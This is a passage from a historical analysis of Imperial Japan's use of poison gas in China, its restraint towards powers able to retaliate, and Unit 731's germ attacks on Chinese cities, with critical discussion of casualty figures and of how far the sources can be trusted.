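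Much of the gas's effect came from panic. Chinese soldiers sometimes mistook harmless smoke for poison gas and fled. The 1939 manual describes three candles driving off a night attack by some 200 men, and reports that later in a campaign the sight of smoke alone could drive troops off. A trained army with masks would have been much harder to frighten.

The record only partly supports Legro's emphasis on military habit. Japan had a gas warfare school at Narashino, near Tokyo, from 1933, and from October 1937 a gas battalion of 1,031 men served with more than twelve divisions in China. But the Chief Chemical Officer's investigators found that senior officers were generally apathetic about gas and disliked the time it took from other training. Preparation made the gas war possible, but the use of gas spread at least as much because it succeeded against poorly protected troops.

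### The advance on Wuhan, 1938

Japanese forces moved up the Yangtze towards Wuhan in the summer and autumn of 1938. Hata later admitted that his troops had used tear gas and sneezing gas in the campaign, and said headquarters in Tokyo had approved his request to use them. Like every other officer the Americans questioned, he denied using blistering agents.

The campaign's first gas orders date from June, when Chinese troops took two documents from dead Japanese officers near the river port of Anqing. One listed chemical units attached to the attacking columns. The other, an attack plan of 8 June, allotted gas canisters to the landing places and to positions outside the city walls. Hollington Tong, a Chinese information official, sent copies to the American military attaché, Colonel Joseph Stilwell, and identified the "green gas" in the plan as chlorine. Stilwell doubted this, though he accepted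 that Japan had used tear and sneezing gas many times. Green meant tear gas in the Japanese colour code, so Tong was probably wrong about the agent but right that the army had planned a gas attack.

Better evidence of a more dangerous agent comes from Matang, a Chinese position further up the river. Between 10 and 12 July a British doctor, H. Talbot, reported on 19 soldiers who had fought there. Four other suspected gas cases had died before he could examine them. Six of the 19 were very seriously ill, nine had acutely inflamed eyes, and eight had ulcers on their legs. Only one of the 4,000 to 5,000 other wounded soldiers he saw in the area's hospitals had an eye disease, so an ordinary infection is an unlikely explanation.

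Talbot diagnosed a gas of the mustard type. M. E. Barker, an American chemical warfare officer who read his report, thought that blindness and paralysis pointed to lewisite or a related arsenic compound. He suspected the Japanese of running a small field test with the Chinese as "test animals". Neither man had a sample of the gas. If either was right, Japanese troops used a blistering agent ten months before Directive 452. They would have done so either under an earlier order that has not survived or without permission, as in Taiwan.

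The 1939 manual gives the attackers' view of several later fights. On 22 August a battalion lit 600 candles in front of Chinese positions beside the Yangtze. The Chinese retreated, and the battalion advanced about four kilometres with two men slightly wounded. On 5 September another battalion used only 95 candles, which covered about two-thirds of the enemy line, and took the position within half an hour with three men wounded. The manual notes in both cases that the Chinese had no protective equipment. The Japanese casualty figures are probably fairly reliable, since commanders had to account for their own men, but the manual gives no count of Chinese dead.

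### Yichang, October 1941

Japan used gas to avoid defeat at Yichang, a river port west of Wuhan. In October 1941, Chinese troops attacked the ring of Japanese strongpoints around the city and broke through. The Japanese then fired gas shells from the rear and flanks.

American officials at first hesitated to believe the early reports. Their attaché in Chongqing called them vague and unreliable, and Soviet officials there doubted them too. But on 27 October, Chinese officials released details based on enquiries by Jack Belden, an American journalist who had just visited the front. Belden had seen casualties and spoken with Red Cross doctors and soldiers, though he had not seen the attack.

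The Chinese figures need more caution. A message of 28 October reported 340 gas shells, about 1,350 gas casualties and 750 deaths in an area of 2,000 by 1,500 yards. A message the next day reported 300 aircraft bombs and more than 1,000 shells. American chemical officers found the second count more plausible because 340 shells seemed too few for such an area. They thought the agent was lewisite, perhaps mixed with mustard gas, as it was in some unexploded Japanese bombs.

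The number of dead remains uncertain. The Chinese figure implies that 56 per cent of the casualties died, a very high rate for a gas attack in China. The victims' lack of protection may explain the rate, or the Chinese may have counted only the worst cases or exaggerated. Japanese army documents support the account of the battle itself. Awaya and Yoshimi concluded from them that only the last-minute use of gas had saved the Japanese from a disastrous defeat.

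At Yichang, as in Italy's crisis of December 1935, an army under attack had more to gain from using gas than it had a few weeks earlier, and its enemy could not respond in kind. China's inability to retaliate removed one reason for the Japanese to hold back, but the threat of defeat explains why they used so much gas on those days.

The Japanese also used blistering agents that year without any such emergency. On 24 July, near Fuqing in the coastal province of Fujian, they fired small gas shells at Chinese troops, who stayed in their positions. The Chinese soldiers said the Japanese did not try to take the ground. Charles Winter, an American missionary, saw 19 of the casualties, some with blisters and open burns. The attack looks like the kind of trial that Directive 452 had ordered two years earlier.

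### Beitan and the war on guerrillas

In May 1942 Japanese troops gassed tunnels at the village of Beitan in northern China. *Poison Gas in World War II*, a page on a history website, cites a 1998 Associated Press story about Japanese foreign ministry papers on the Chinese trial of an officer who had ordered the use of gas in northern China that month. The trial may have concerned Beitan, since the date and region match, but the citation does not name the village.

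Gas was particularly dangerous in tunnels, where even a vomiting agent that usually disabled men in the open could kill people who could not escape. The 1939 manual describes Chinese soldiers dying of asphyxiation from "special toxic smoke", which disproves the officers' later claim that the milder agents caused neither death nor lasting injury. As at Zeret in Ethiopia, gas also let the attackers avoid fighting underground.

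Beitan was part of a wider series of operations in northern China, which the Chinese called the "Three-All" campaigns: burn all, kill all, loot all. Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* summarises a history of chemical warfare that Chi Hsueh-jen wrote for the Chinese army in 1991. Chi counts 423 gas attacks on Communist guerrillas, with more than 33,000 casualties, many of them civilians. That averages 78 casualties per attack, compared with 28 in attacks on regular troops. Much of the difference could be because the guerrillas and civilians sheltered in crowded spaces and had no masks. Guerrillas may also have recorded only their worst losses, since small attacks in remote villages were easily forgotten.

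### How many attacks and casualties

| Count | Gas attacks | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, 1941 | 876 | No total given |
| Nationalist government, 1946 | 1,312 | 36,968 |
| Chinese army records cited by Tanaka | No total given | At least 2,000 dead and 35,000 injured |
| Chi, 1991 | 2,091 | About 80,000 |

General Sherman Miles of US military intelligence, who passed on the 1941 figure, said he could not check it. Yuki Tanaka published his own figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1988, and the Associated Press reported it in *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*. His total and the Nationalist one probably come from the same records, because they are so close.

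The Nationalist count is almost certainly too low, because nearly all of it comes from battles fought by regular armies. Chi added army telegrams and the accounts of Japanese prisoners, and included attacks on guerrillas and civilians. His book has a political purpose, since China was pressing Japan to remove the shells it had abandoned. But Awaya, a leading Japanese authority, called the book highly reliable and found that it agreed with Japanese army sources on many points.

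Guerrillas and civilians were about 41 per cent of the casualties in Chi's figures. In the other article, Wakabayashi puts the share of Communist troops and civilians at almost 80 per cent. This may be a mistake, since the 1,668 attacks on regular forces were 80 per cent of all the attacks Chi counted.

Of the 47,000 casualties among regular forces, Chi counts about 6,000 as deaths. The share is low partly because only 125 of the 671 attacks in which he could identify the gas involved mustard gas or another lethal agent. Casualty lists may also understate how deadly the milder agents were. Awaya argues that Japanese troops often used gas to disable men and then killed them with bullets, swords or bayonets. The manual's description of Guzhen fits this. A doctor who later found a bayonet wound would not have counted the man as a victim of gas.

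### Did the army cite China's inability to retaliate?

None of the orders in the table gives China's inability to retaliate in kind as a reason. The manuals discuss gas in terms of wind, ground, surprise and, above all, the enemy's lack of masks and training. Their tactical advice takes no account of the chance of a Chinese gas attack in return. The Soviet Union did have gas, yet the 1938 manual's chapter on the recent border fighting there still bases its assessment of the prospects for using gas largely on how poorly Soviet soldiers had been trained to protect themselves.

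This evidence supports the military-usefulness explanation more than the reprisal one, but the manuals are not the best place to look for evidence that Japan feared retaliation. They were written to teach officers how to use a weapon that the high command had already authorised. The high command may have taken China's weakness for granted when it authorised gas, just as Italian planners did with Ethiopia's.

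In October 1937 the Japanese army set up a field laboratory in Shanghai to study Chinese preparedness for chemical warfare, and it sent four research sections to China with similar duties. These missions suggest that the army checked what China could do before expanding its own attacks. They do not establish that it feared Chinese gas, because "preparedness" could mean masks as well as gas shells.

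After the war, most of the officers questioned said that using gas on Western powers would have required the emperor's personal decision, because those powers could retaliate against Japan. They described gas in China as an operational matter for the army. This is the most direct testimony that an opponent's ability to retaliate changed how Japan decided whether to use gas, but it came from defeated men who had reason to play down the emperor's part in China.

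### Secrecy and what it was for

Military police watched the workers on Ōkunoshima, who could be charged with treason for talking about their jobs. The government removed the island from its maps, by 1937 according to Doglia or in 1939 according to Tanaka. Wooden planks blocked the view of the island from passing trains. The plan for the Anqing attack included the instruction "burn after use".

Most of this is weak evidence of motive. Armies commonly hide weapons factories and attack plans, and the papers burned in August 1945 were not only about gas. Japan was also open about its interest in gas. A popular science magazine put a gas mask on its cover in April 1933, and a military textbook of 1936 presented gas as a "humane weapon" that rarely killed. The textbook weakens Price and Tannenwald's argument that gas was no longer defended as humane by the 1930s, although it was written for soldiers,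 not foreign governments.

The manuals give practical reasons for mixing gas with ordinary smoke. The smoke revealed the wind, stretched a short supply of gas and made the screen last longer, so that the enemy had to keep up protective measures. It would also have made the gas harder to identify, and an officer may also have wanted that concealment. The practice alone does not show which motive mattered more.

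Chinese soldiers knew when they had been gassed, so secrecy mainly hid the attacks from outsiders. Foreign governments were persuaded by physical evidence and foreign witnesses: the candle from the Yangtze front, Talbot's patients and Belden's enquiries at Yichang. Collecting spent canisters and keeping gas away from places where foreigners lived would have deprived those governments of both. Such precautions are consistent with fear of exposure as well as fear of reprisal.

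Before December 1941, no foreign power had promised to retaliate with gas if Japan used it in China. Japan therefore probably kept its gas use secret in those years because it feared protests and sanctions, the same fear behind the 1937 ban on lethal gas. After Roosevelt's warning in June 1942, it could also have been trying to avoid American retaliation.

Japanese officers whom the Americans questioned insisted that tear gas and sneezing gas were not "poison gases" under international law. A supporter of the norm view could take this as a sign that they still felt a need to excuse themselves, but they were facing possible trial, so their argument is poor evidence of what they had believed in 1938. In 1985 Fukuda Masaki, an officer at the Japanese military's chemical school, was still making a similar claim about the red agent, comparing it to the gas that police use against riots.

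### The munitions left in China

Wakabayashi wrote in 1992 that the Japanese army had left about two million gas shells and canisters in China, mostly in the north-east, and that some were still leaking. By Doglia's figures, that would be more than a quarter of the roughly seven million gas munitions the army made, which means that many never reached a battlefield.

China wanted Japan to take full responsibility for removing the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China, but a draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have made both countries responsible. The final convention, of 1993, requires a member state to destroy any chemical weapons it has abandoned on another member's territory. *Poison Gas in World War II* cites a news report that in September 2003 Chinese and Japanese experts were dismantling gas shells found near Luquan.

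## Did Japan hold back where reprisal was possible?

While Japan was using gas in China, its army also fought the Soviet Union, in border clashes in 1938 and 1939, and the United States and Britain, from December 1941. All three had gas of their own. The Japanese army had the same gas factory and manuals behind it in every case, but with small exceptions it used gas only on the Chinese. This fits the view that fear of reprisal governed the use of gas much better than the view that military habit did. But Japan also went on gassing Chinese troops after the United States threatened in 1942 to retaliate on China's behalf, and its restraint towards the Western powers has other possible explanations.

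### Soviet forces, 1938–1939

When the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol, it reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In February 1938 its defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said that if enemies used gas or germs, his country was fully prepared to use them too, "against aggressors on their own soil". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes the speech in its history of chemical and biological warfare. Wakabayashi writes that Soviet forces in the Far East had mustard gas, though he does not say when they received it.

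Soviet and Japanese troops fought near Lake Khasan in the summer of 1938 and at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border, from May to September 1939. At Khalkhin Gol the Soviets nearly destroyed a Japanese division. SIPRI's catalogue of alleged gas attacks includes many improbable ones but none from either battle. Japan's germ warfare unit reportedly contaminated river water at Khalkhin Gol, but did so in secret.

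The Japanese army had reasons to use gas at Khalkhin Gol. Its 1938 manual rated Soviet soldiers as poorly trained in gas protection, and by August 1939 it was facing a serious defeat. It did not use gas there, but two years later, in similar trouble at Yichang, it fired gas shells at the Chinese. The difference supports the view that Japan held back for fear of reprisal in kind, but does not prove it. Much of the Japanese army was occupied in China, and Tokyo wanted to keep the border fighting from becoming a general war. A gas attack could have started one even if the Soviets had replied only with tanks and bombers.

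The army did not rule out using gas on the Soviets in a larger war. On 15 May 1939, days after the first clashes at Khalkhin Gol, Emperor Hirohito approved an order for field studies of chemical warfare along the border. According to Herbert Bix's biography of Hirohito, as quoted by Far Outliers, it is unclear what the studies involved. In 1941 the army formed three gas battalions and five independent gas companies in Manchuria, with tanks, trucks and portable sprayers. It also gave the Kwantung Army, its force there, a chemical section of 1,555 men. According to the Chief Chemical Officer's report of 1946, the section was to train the rest of the Kwantung Army and fight in "offensive gas warfare".

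The new units' stated role went beyond retaliation. An enemy's ability to reply in kind may therefore have deterred Japan from using gas in a limited border war, but not from planning to use it in an all-out war. The army disbanded the battalions in 1942 and the companies in 1943, but kept the chemical section until the end of the war.

### The orders of 1941

General Sugiyama Hajime, the army chief of staff, issued the July 1941 ban on gas in southern Indochina. Bix presumes the reason was fear of Western retaliation. Even if so, Japan gave up little, because the French authorities had agreed to let the Japanese in and there was no resistance for gas to overcome. The ban makes most sense as a precaution against local commanders, some of whom had been using gas in China for years.

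When Japan attacked the Western powers in December, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas on them. The Chief Chemical Officer's report does not give the order's text or exact date. Japanese planners considered the possibility of a gas war. *Japanese Toxic Smoke Candles* (1942), from the American intelligence bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, mentions a Japanese manual for the south-west Pacific that discussed possible British use of gas.

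The first months of the war are a poor test of the order, because Japan took Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies so quickly that it had little need of gas. Its restraint after it began to lose is better evidence.

### Gas attacks on American and British troops

Some Japanese soldiers used gas on American troops despite the order. SIPRI reports that they lit irritant smoke candles and threw hydrogen cyanide grenades during the island campaigns, including on Guadalcanal in January 1943, shortly before Japan abandoned the island. It attributes these attacks to junior officers and individual soldiers in desperate positions, without permission from the high command.

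The evidence for attacks on British forces is weaker. One unconfirmed report describes mustard gas bombs falling on Singapore in December 1941. Chinese troops fighting in Burma as Britain's allies said they had encountered gas during the Japanese advance through Toungoo. Japan accused its enemies of using both gas and germs in Burma, and SIPRI thinks this may have been a response to the Chinese charge.

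Japanese soldiers in danger of being overrun on Guadalcanal had gas grenades and thought them worth throwing. This is evidence against the view that Japan spared the Americans only because gas was useless against them. Whatever restrained the army as a whole came from higher up the chain of command.

The United States did not answer these attacks with gas. According to the Chief Chemical Officer's report, Japan was also prepared to overlook small local attacks by the Allies to avoid a general gas war. Schelling's limit of "no gas" was therefore less strict in the Pacific than he supposed. Both governments seem to have been willing to tolerate limited use of gas if it looked like the act of a few soldiers rather than a decision by the other side's leaders.

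### Did Roosevelt's warning protect China?

The United States was threatening to retaliate with gas on behalf of China, which could not do so itself. Japanese intelligence did report that Chinese artillery had fired phosgene shells at Japanese divisions in September 1938. If that happened, SIPRI suggests, the shells may have been captured from the Japanese. The report did not make the high command more careful, since it ordered trials of blistering agents eight months later. American gas might threaten Japan in a way that a few Chinese shells did not.

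SIPRI dates the Japanese gas attack on the tunnels at Beitan to 28 May 1942. Roosevelt issued his warning eight days later, on 5 June. According to Time, he had been reading reports on Japanese gas from General Stilwell in Burma and from an American military mission in Chongqing.

Roosevelt could have acted sooner. By November 1941 General Miles of US military intelligence had compiled a file on Japanese gas attacks, and the president was first on its distribution list. The Allies did nothing in the weeks after the warning to make it more convincing. In July 1942 Wellington Koo, the Chinese ambassador in London, submitted a detailed written appeal about Japanese gas to the Pacific War Council. Wakabayashi recounts that the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand all ignored it.

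Japan continued to use gas. In December 1943 Chinese officers in northern Hunan showed captured canisters and shells to British, American and Russian observers. *Jap. Gas Equipment*, a newspaper report from Chongqing, quotes a Chinese general as saying that the worst gas used there disabled men for an hour or more but killed nobody. His claim is modest and fits the effects of the Japanese vomiting agent, so it is easier to believe than many wartime accusations. In April 1944 China's official news agency alleged another attack north-west of Zhengzhou, but the Wanganui Chronicle's *Alleged Japanese Use of Gas* (1944) gave no supporting detail.

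Hengyang, in southern Hunan, is the strongest case. According to SIPRI, Japanese troops used blistering agents near the town in June 1944, and two American officers then inspected the casualties. The United States therefore had evidence from its own officers that Japan was doing what Roosevelt had threatened to punish, but it did not retaliate.

The Chinese totals allow only a rough comparison of the years before and after the warning. China claimed 876 gas attacks between July 1937 and November 1941, and in 1946 the Nationalist government put the total at 1,312. If the two counts used the same standards, the other 436 attacks fell in the last 45 months of the war, and the average dropped from about 17 attacks a month to about 10.

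This drop of around 40 per cent is weak evidence that the warning worked. The later period includes almost seven months before Roosevelt spoke, and nobody has shown that the two counts are comparable. SIPRI gives another Chinese figure of 889 attacks before 1939, but the date is probably a mistake, since the Chinese government claimed slightly fewer in late 1941. Japan was also moving troops and aircraft to the Pacific, which would have reduced gas attacks in China even without a threat from Washington.

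Japan cut back its preparations for gas attacks in 1942. The gas school at Narashino stopped teaching offensive methods, and the army disbanded or reassigned most of its offensive gas units. School officials told the Americans that the emperor feared troops would use gas without authority. The warning may have contributed to this fear, but so may the order of December 1941, which any commander with gas could have broken.

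The reprisal view can explain why the warning failed. A threat deters only if the attacker thinks it will probably be carried out (q in the earlier inequality) and expects it to hurt (L). In 1942 L was small, because the United States had no bases from which it could bomb Japan regularly. By the summer of 1944 American bombers were coming within range and L was very large, but Japan had by then watched the United States do nothing about gas in China for two years. SIPRI thinks this is probably why Japanese officers came to believe that the Americans would not use gas. The American retaliation plan that SIPRI describes was for responding to gas attacks on American troops. If the plan did not cover attacks in China, the Japanese had judged the threat correctly.

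### The orders to stop, 1944

Japan tried hardest to avoid a gas war in 1944, in its dealings with the Western powers. On 15 February the pope's representative in Washington passed on Japan's assurance that it would not use gas if the United States did not. The US State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* lists this message and an American reply of 30 March. In this exchange, the two enemies stated explicitly the kind of bargain that Schelling thought warring governments would usually have to reach without talking.

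That summer American forces landed in the Mariana Islands, which would give them air bases within reach of Tokyo. The Army General Staff wanted to defend the islands with gas. General Tojo Hideki, then prime minister, war minister and army chief of staff, said after the war that he had expressly forbidden it. He cited Japan's obligations under international law, the far greater American capacity to produce gas, and the danger of air attacks on Japan's crowded cities.

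At about the same time, the army ended gas production and recalled gas munitions from troops in the field to depots in the rear. According to the Chief Chemical Officer's report, the recall came because Japanese leaders thought Germany might use gas in desperation and the Allies would then retaliate against Japan as well, and they did not want an isolated unit to provide a pretext for retaliation.

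Captured orders from July 1944 forbade Japanese troops around Leyte, in the Philippines, to use gas munitions without special permission, according to an American army account reproduced on Chicago Boyz, a history and politics blog. Because the Allies were ready for chemical warfare, "no excuse would be given them for retaliation".

| Date | Policy towards the Western powers | Gas in China |
|---|---|---|
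| December 1941 | Field commanders must not use gas | Use continues |
| May–June 1942 | The order remains in force | Attack at Beitan, followed by Roosevelt's warning |
| February 1944 | Japan offers mutual restraint to the United States | Chinese officers have recently displayed captured gas shells |
| June–July 1944 | Recall of gas munitions, orders at Leyte | Blistering agents near Hengyang |
| Late 1944 | Production of gas has ended | Tear gas and vomiting agents still permitted |

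Tojo and Field Marshal Hata said the policy of using irritant gases in China lasted until at least late 1944. Chinese documents allege attacks up to 8 May 1945. The recall therefore did not end the gas war in China, and no known order ended it before the surrender.

By early 1945 the Japanese seemed more worried about an Allied gas attack than interested in making one. Brunskill and Davidson-Pratt (1945), who had toured Allied intelligence agencies in the region for the British, reported this as the general opinion. The Americans could not immediately have done as much as Japan feared. According to SIPRI, which follows Brown's study, the gas readily available in the Pacific in mid-1945 could have contaminated only about 11 square kilometres, and the planned retaliation would have required some 48 more shiploads.

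### How far to trust the interrogations

Much of this account comes from Japanese officers whom the Americans questioned in 1945 and 1946. The Chief Chemical Officer's report, written by two American officers, warned that all of them feared prosecution, but described Tojo as generally reliable because he had been closest to policy. His closeness to policy explains what he knew but is no reason to think he told it truthfully. He was facing trial for his life, and Sugiyama, whom he named as supporting his decision, had killed himself in September 1945.

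Tojo's appeal to international law is the least convincing of his three reasons, because it was the one most likely to help him in court. Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, although it was bound by the older Hague rules. If respect for law had been decisive, Japanese troops should not have used blistering agents against the Chinese at Hengyang, as they did while Tojo was still in charge of the army. Nothing in his recorded answers suggests that he thought the rules applied only between certain states, as a supporter of Price might argue.

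His other two reasons are more believable, since a general gained nothing in court by admitting that he had held back out of weakness. Some doubt remains, because the interrogators belonged to the American gas warfare service and may have welcomed the news that American gas had frightened Japan. Senior officers also had reason to blame disobedient juniors for every attack on American troops.

The Leyte orders are useful evidence because the army wrote them for its own troops in wartime, with no foreign court in mind. They give fear of retaliation as a reason for not using gas. No comparable document has been found for the Italian army or for Japanese forces in China.

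The officers also seem to contradict one another about whether they expected gas attacks. One said that "we knew that the Americans would not use gas warfare", and in 1944 the army disbanded its 15 motorised decontamination companies because it thought the Allies would not use gas. Yet that same year it was withdrawing gas munitions because it feared retaliation. These beliefs are compatible if the Japanese thought the Americans would retaliate but not strike first, as Roosevelt had promised in 1943. The American report concluded that his combined warning and promise gave the Japanese "great comfort". On this reading, Roosevelt reassured Japan about its own cities without protecting China.

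### Masks, supplies, terrain and air power

Allied troops had masks and training, so gas would have gained Japan less against them than against the Chinese. SIPRI concludes from the interrogations that senior Japanese officers saw some use for gas against a badly protected enemy but little against a modern army. This view probably explains much of their lack of interest in gas in 1942 and 1943. It cannot fully explain 1944, when the General Staff wanted to use gas in the Marianas and Tojo had to refuse.

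SIPRI judges that the overwhelming constraint at first was the shortage of gas and the difficulty of supplying it, but that fear of retaliation became a stronger one during 1944. Most of Japan's gas was in China or with the forces facing the Soviet Union, and moving it to the islands would have required ships, which the Americans were sinking in large numbers. Japan was also short of raw materials for gas and rubber for masks. Doglia adds that poor logistics and the division between army and navy hampered the manufacture and use of gas.

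These shortages were real, but production ended in 1944 partly because Japan had chosen restraint. According to the American report, Japan converted its gas plants to other work once it had decided not to start a gas war. The location of the stocks was also partly a choice, because an army that intended to use gas on the Americans could have shipped some to the islands in 1942, when conditions were easier.

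Island fighting gave Japan more reason both to use gas and to fear reprisal. Mustard gas on a landing beach might have caused heavy losses among men wading ashore, and SIPRI lists defence against a landing among the situations where the incentive to use gas was strongest. But Japanese garrisons in caves and tunnels would have suffered badly if the Americans had replied with gas.

Losing control of the air also made gas less useful to Japan and left its cities open to retaliation. In 1945 Japanese planners considered but rejected using gas against an invasion of the home islands. They had too little gas, and they needed their few remaining aircraft to carry explosives in suicide attacks on the invasion fleet. Japan had also given civilians fewer than ten million masks and built only four public gas shelters. By then, either the limited usefulness of gas or the risk of retaliation might have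 been enough to stop a gas attack.

Leyte is a better test than the home islands because the defenders there had gas at hand. American troops who landed in October 1944 found tear gas, vomiting gas and hydrogen cyanide munitions in the dumps. Prisoners said that every unit from company size upwards had toxic munitions, including blister-gas shells. The summer recall had evidently not reached all of the Philippines. The quantity may have been too small to change the battle, but Japanese troops had used a few hundred gas candles successfully in China. On Leyte they were losing, and they had orders not to give the Americans a reason to retaliate.

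## Japan's germ attacks in China: does the reprisal view cover a hidden weapon?

At Khalkhin Gol in 1939, the Japanese army used no gas on Soviet troops, although it was losing. Yet its germ warfare unit apparently used another banned weapon against them, putting typhoid and other bacteria into a river that supplied their water.

Supporters of the reprisal view could argue that a government cannot retaliate for an attack it does not know about. Soldiers in a gas cloud know at once that they have been attacked, but people with typhoid or plague may blame bad water or rats. An attacker who counts on this could use germs on a strong enemy almost as safely as on a weak one. Most of Japan's germ attacks were on China, which could not have replied in kind anyway, so the most useful tests are the 1939 river attack and the later proposals to use germs on the Americans.

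### Unit 731 and its sister units

The germ programme began with Ishii Shirō, an army doctor who had spent two years visiting American and European research laboratories. According to Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he took the idea from the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol. Ishii argued that governments would not have banned germ weapons unless the weapons had real potential.

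Army leaders approved a laboratory for Ishii at the military medical school in Tokyo in 1932. The following year he began experiments on prisoners at Beiyinhe, a village near Harbin in Manchuria, where the doctors worked under false names. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) traces the next step to an April 1936 memo in which the Kwantung Army's chief of staff asked the war ministry for permanent units. Emperor Hirohito approved them within months. Ishii's unit became known as Unit 731, though its official name was the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department. A second, Unit 100, worked on diseases of horses and other livestock.

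Between 1938 and 1942 the army added sister units in Beijing, Guangzhou, Nanjing and Singapore. By the end of 1939 the network had 10,045 staff, nearly half of them in Tokyo and at Unit 731's headquarters in Pingfang, outside Harbin. Many of the researchers were civilians from leading universities.

Unit 731 killed prisoners, most of them Chinese, by infecting them with diseases, and its doctors dissected some of them alive. Historians generally estimate that about 3,000 people died at Pingfang. Tsuneishi finds 850 deaths up to July 1943 in specimen lists and in reports by American investigators, who obtained the unit's data in exchange for immunity from prosecution.

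The approval for the field attacks is less well documented. The historian Herbert Bix, in a passage reproduced by Far Outliers, writes that Hirohito sanctioned the first experimental use of germ weapons in China in 1940, but concedes that no surviving document directly links him to it. As with the gas directives, the argument rests on procedure. The emperor normally saw the orders to Unit 731 and did not seal orders without reading them, so the inference is reasonable. The directives came from the army chief of staff, which is good evidence that the attacks were army policy.

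Some of those involved knew they were breaking a rule. *Cultural context in medical ethics* reports that Ishii told new staff their work was "completely opposite" to a doctor's duty to cure disease. He was speaking to his own subordinates and not trying to persuade a foreign government, so his remark is better evidence of a norm than most public excuses. But he was referring to a medical norm, and he continued the work despite it.

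Later statements are weaker evidence. In 2016, seventy years after the war, Tanizaki Hitoshi, a medic at the unit's branch in Hailar, near the Soviet border, said he had come to realise that the unit violated international law, according to Xinhua's *New evidence reaffirms Japan's germ warfare crimes in China* (2026). General Yamada Otozō, the last commander of the Kwantung Army, told his Soviet captors that "the law did not explicitly forbid" the experiments. His remark is in Soviet interrogation files that Russia supplied to China, described in Xinhua's *Khabarovsk Trial archives expose Unit 731 confession details*. Yamada was defending himself at a trial and had changed his story several times, so he may never have believed this claim.

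### Attacks on Chinese cities

Ishii's group tried two main methods. Aircraft dropped plague-carrying fleas over cities, hoping the fleas would infect people, who would then infect others. To spread cholera and typhoid, the group contaminated water and food that the enemy was likely to use. A successful attack would have used little ammunition and weakened an army or emptied a city long after the attackers had left. Unit 731 supplied the bacteria for the attacks in central China, and Unit 1644 in Nanjing was the forward base.

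One of the first targets was Quzhou, an inland city in Zhejiang province. A Japanese aircraft flew over it on 4 October 1940, and plague broke out more than five weeks later, in November. Chinese health officials counted 21 deaths in the first outbreak. The delay makes it harder to prove that the aircraft brought the disease.

The case of Ningbo, a port in the same province, is much stronger. Japanese bombers dropped infected fleas on the city centre on 27 October, and the first victim died three days later. By 3 November, 37 people were dead and doctors had identified plague. The authorities had already sealed off the area, which slowed the epidemic, and the last two victims died on 2 December. A figure of more than 1,500 deaths circulates, but two local researchers later traced the dead and listed all 106 by name in a study published in 1994.

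Tsuneishi considers Ningbo a military failure, because the army risked heavy bombers on a low flight to kill about a hundred people. Plague is so alarming that doctors and officials reacted quickly. Ishii himself was disappointed. In February 1941 he told his superior that spreading disease on purpose was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought".

On 28 November 1940, three aircraft dropped small granules over Jinhua, also in Zhejiang. Hospital staff collected some and found what looked like plague bacteria, but nobody caught the disease. The people of Jinhua had heard about Ningbo and seen the aircraft, two warnings they would not have had in a natural epidemic.

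In the autumn of 1941 the Japanese attacked Changde, about 1,000 kilometres inland from Shanghai. Tsuneishi credits Chinese precautions with keeping casualties there in single figures, and concludes that dropping plague fleas on cities was quite ineffective. Local investigators later gave a far higher toll, which may include casualties after the first outbreak.

### Cholera among Japanese troops

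In the spring of 1942, after the American raid on Tokyo in April, the Japanese army began a campaign through Zhejiang and neighbouring Jiangxi to destroy airfields that American bombers might use. Ishii's men used germs there, mainly cholera, on a much larger scale than they had in the cities. The campaign lasted into September, so some of these attacks may have come after Roosevelt's warning of 5 June about gas.

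Disease spread to Japanese soldiers who entered the contaminated areas. A Japanese medic captured by American forces in late 1944 said that more than 10,000 men had fallen ill in a short time. He had seen figures at the water supply headquarters in Nanjing showing more than 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera, but he thought the true number was higher because officers tended to understate unpleasant figures.

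Japanese figures for the campaign partly support his account. They list 11,812 men of the 13th Army as ill, which is close to his total. But they give only 1,620 deaths from all causes for the two Japanese armies involved, fewer than he attributed to disease alone. Either the published figures are too low, as he suspected, or he misremembered. Cholera and dysentery were also common in armies on the march, so Ishii's germs may not have caused every case. None of these numbers includes Chinese civilians, who depended on the same water.

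Tsuneishi writes that the general staff lost all confidence in germ weapons after this campaign. It wanted a method that would protect its own troops, and Unit 731 spent the next two years developing a plague bomb. The setback had nothing to do with retaliation. Marshal Badoglio had reportedly refused to use germs in Ethiopia because nobody could predict their effects, a problem the Japanese discovered when they used them in China.

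### Why the death tolls differ so much

| Source of the figure | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Local researchers, 1994 | 106 | Named victims at Ningbo |
| Tsuneishi | Casualties in single figures | First outbreak at Changde |
| Changde investigators | 7,643 | Named victims in the city and surrounding area |
| Dyson | About 140,000 to 226,000 | Unit 731's germ weapons |
| Global Times | More than 300,000 | All of China |
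| Cox | Possibly more than 500,000 | All Chinese killed by Japanese germ warfare |

The three higher figures come from Dyson's doctoral thesis, *Unit 731 & the American Cover Up* (2022); Global Times' *New archives on notorious Unit 731 reveal Japanese military's cover-up*; and Cox's US Navy history, *I-400 and Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night* (2021). Dyson calls his range conservative, but he takes it from a general book on insects as weapons. Global Times takes its number from China's state news agency. Grunden and Tuovinen give the widest range, from tens to hundreds of thousands, and combine deaths with other casualties across Asia.

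Only the two lists of names are based on local records and interviews. The Changde list comes from an investigation that local people began in the 1990s. It includes villagers who died as plague spread from the city, which probably explains most of the difference from Tsuneishi's figure. It also relies partly on what relatives remembered half a century later, and some may have mistaken other fatal illnesses for plague.

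The death totals in the hundreds of thousands must come mostly from large epidemics that lasted months or years, especially after the 1942 campaign. It would take about 2,800 outbreaks as deadly as Ningbo's to kill 300,000 people, and nobody has documented anywhere near that many attacks. But cholera and plague also occurred naturally in wartime China, where millions of refugees lacked clean water and doctors. To estimate how many people Japan's germs killed, a historian needs to know how many would have died of those diseases anyway, and the records are too poor to establish that.

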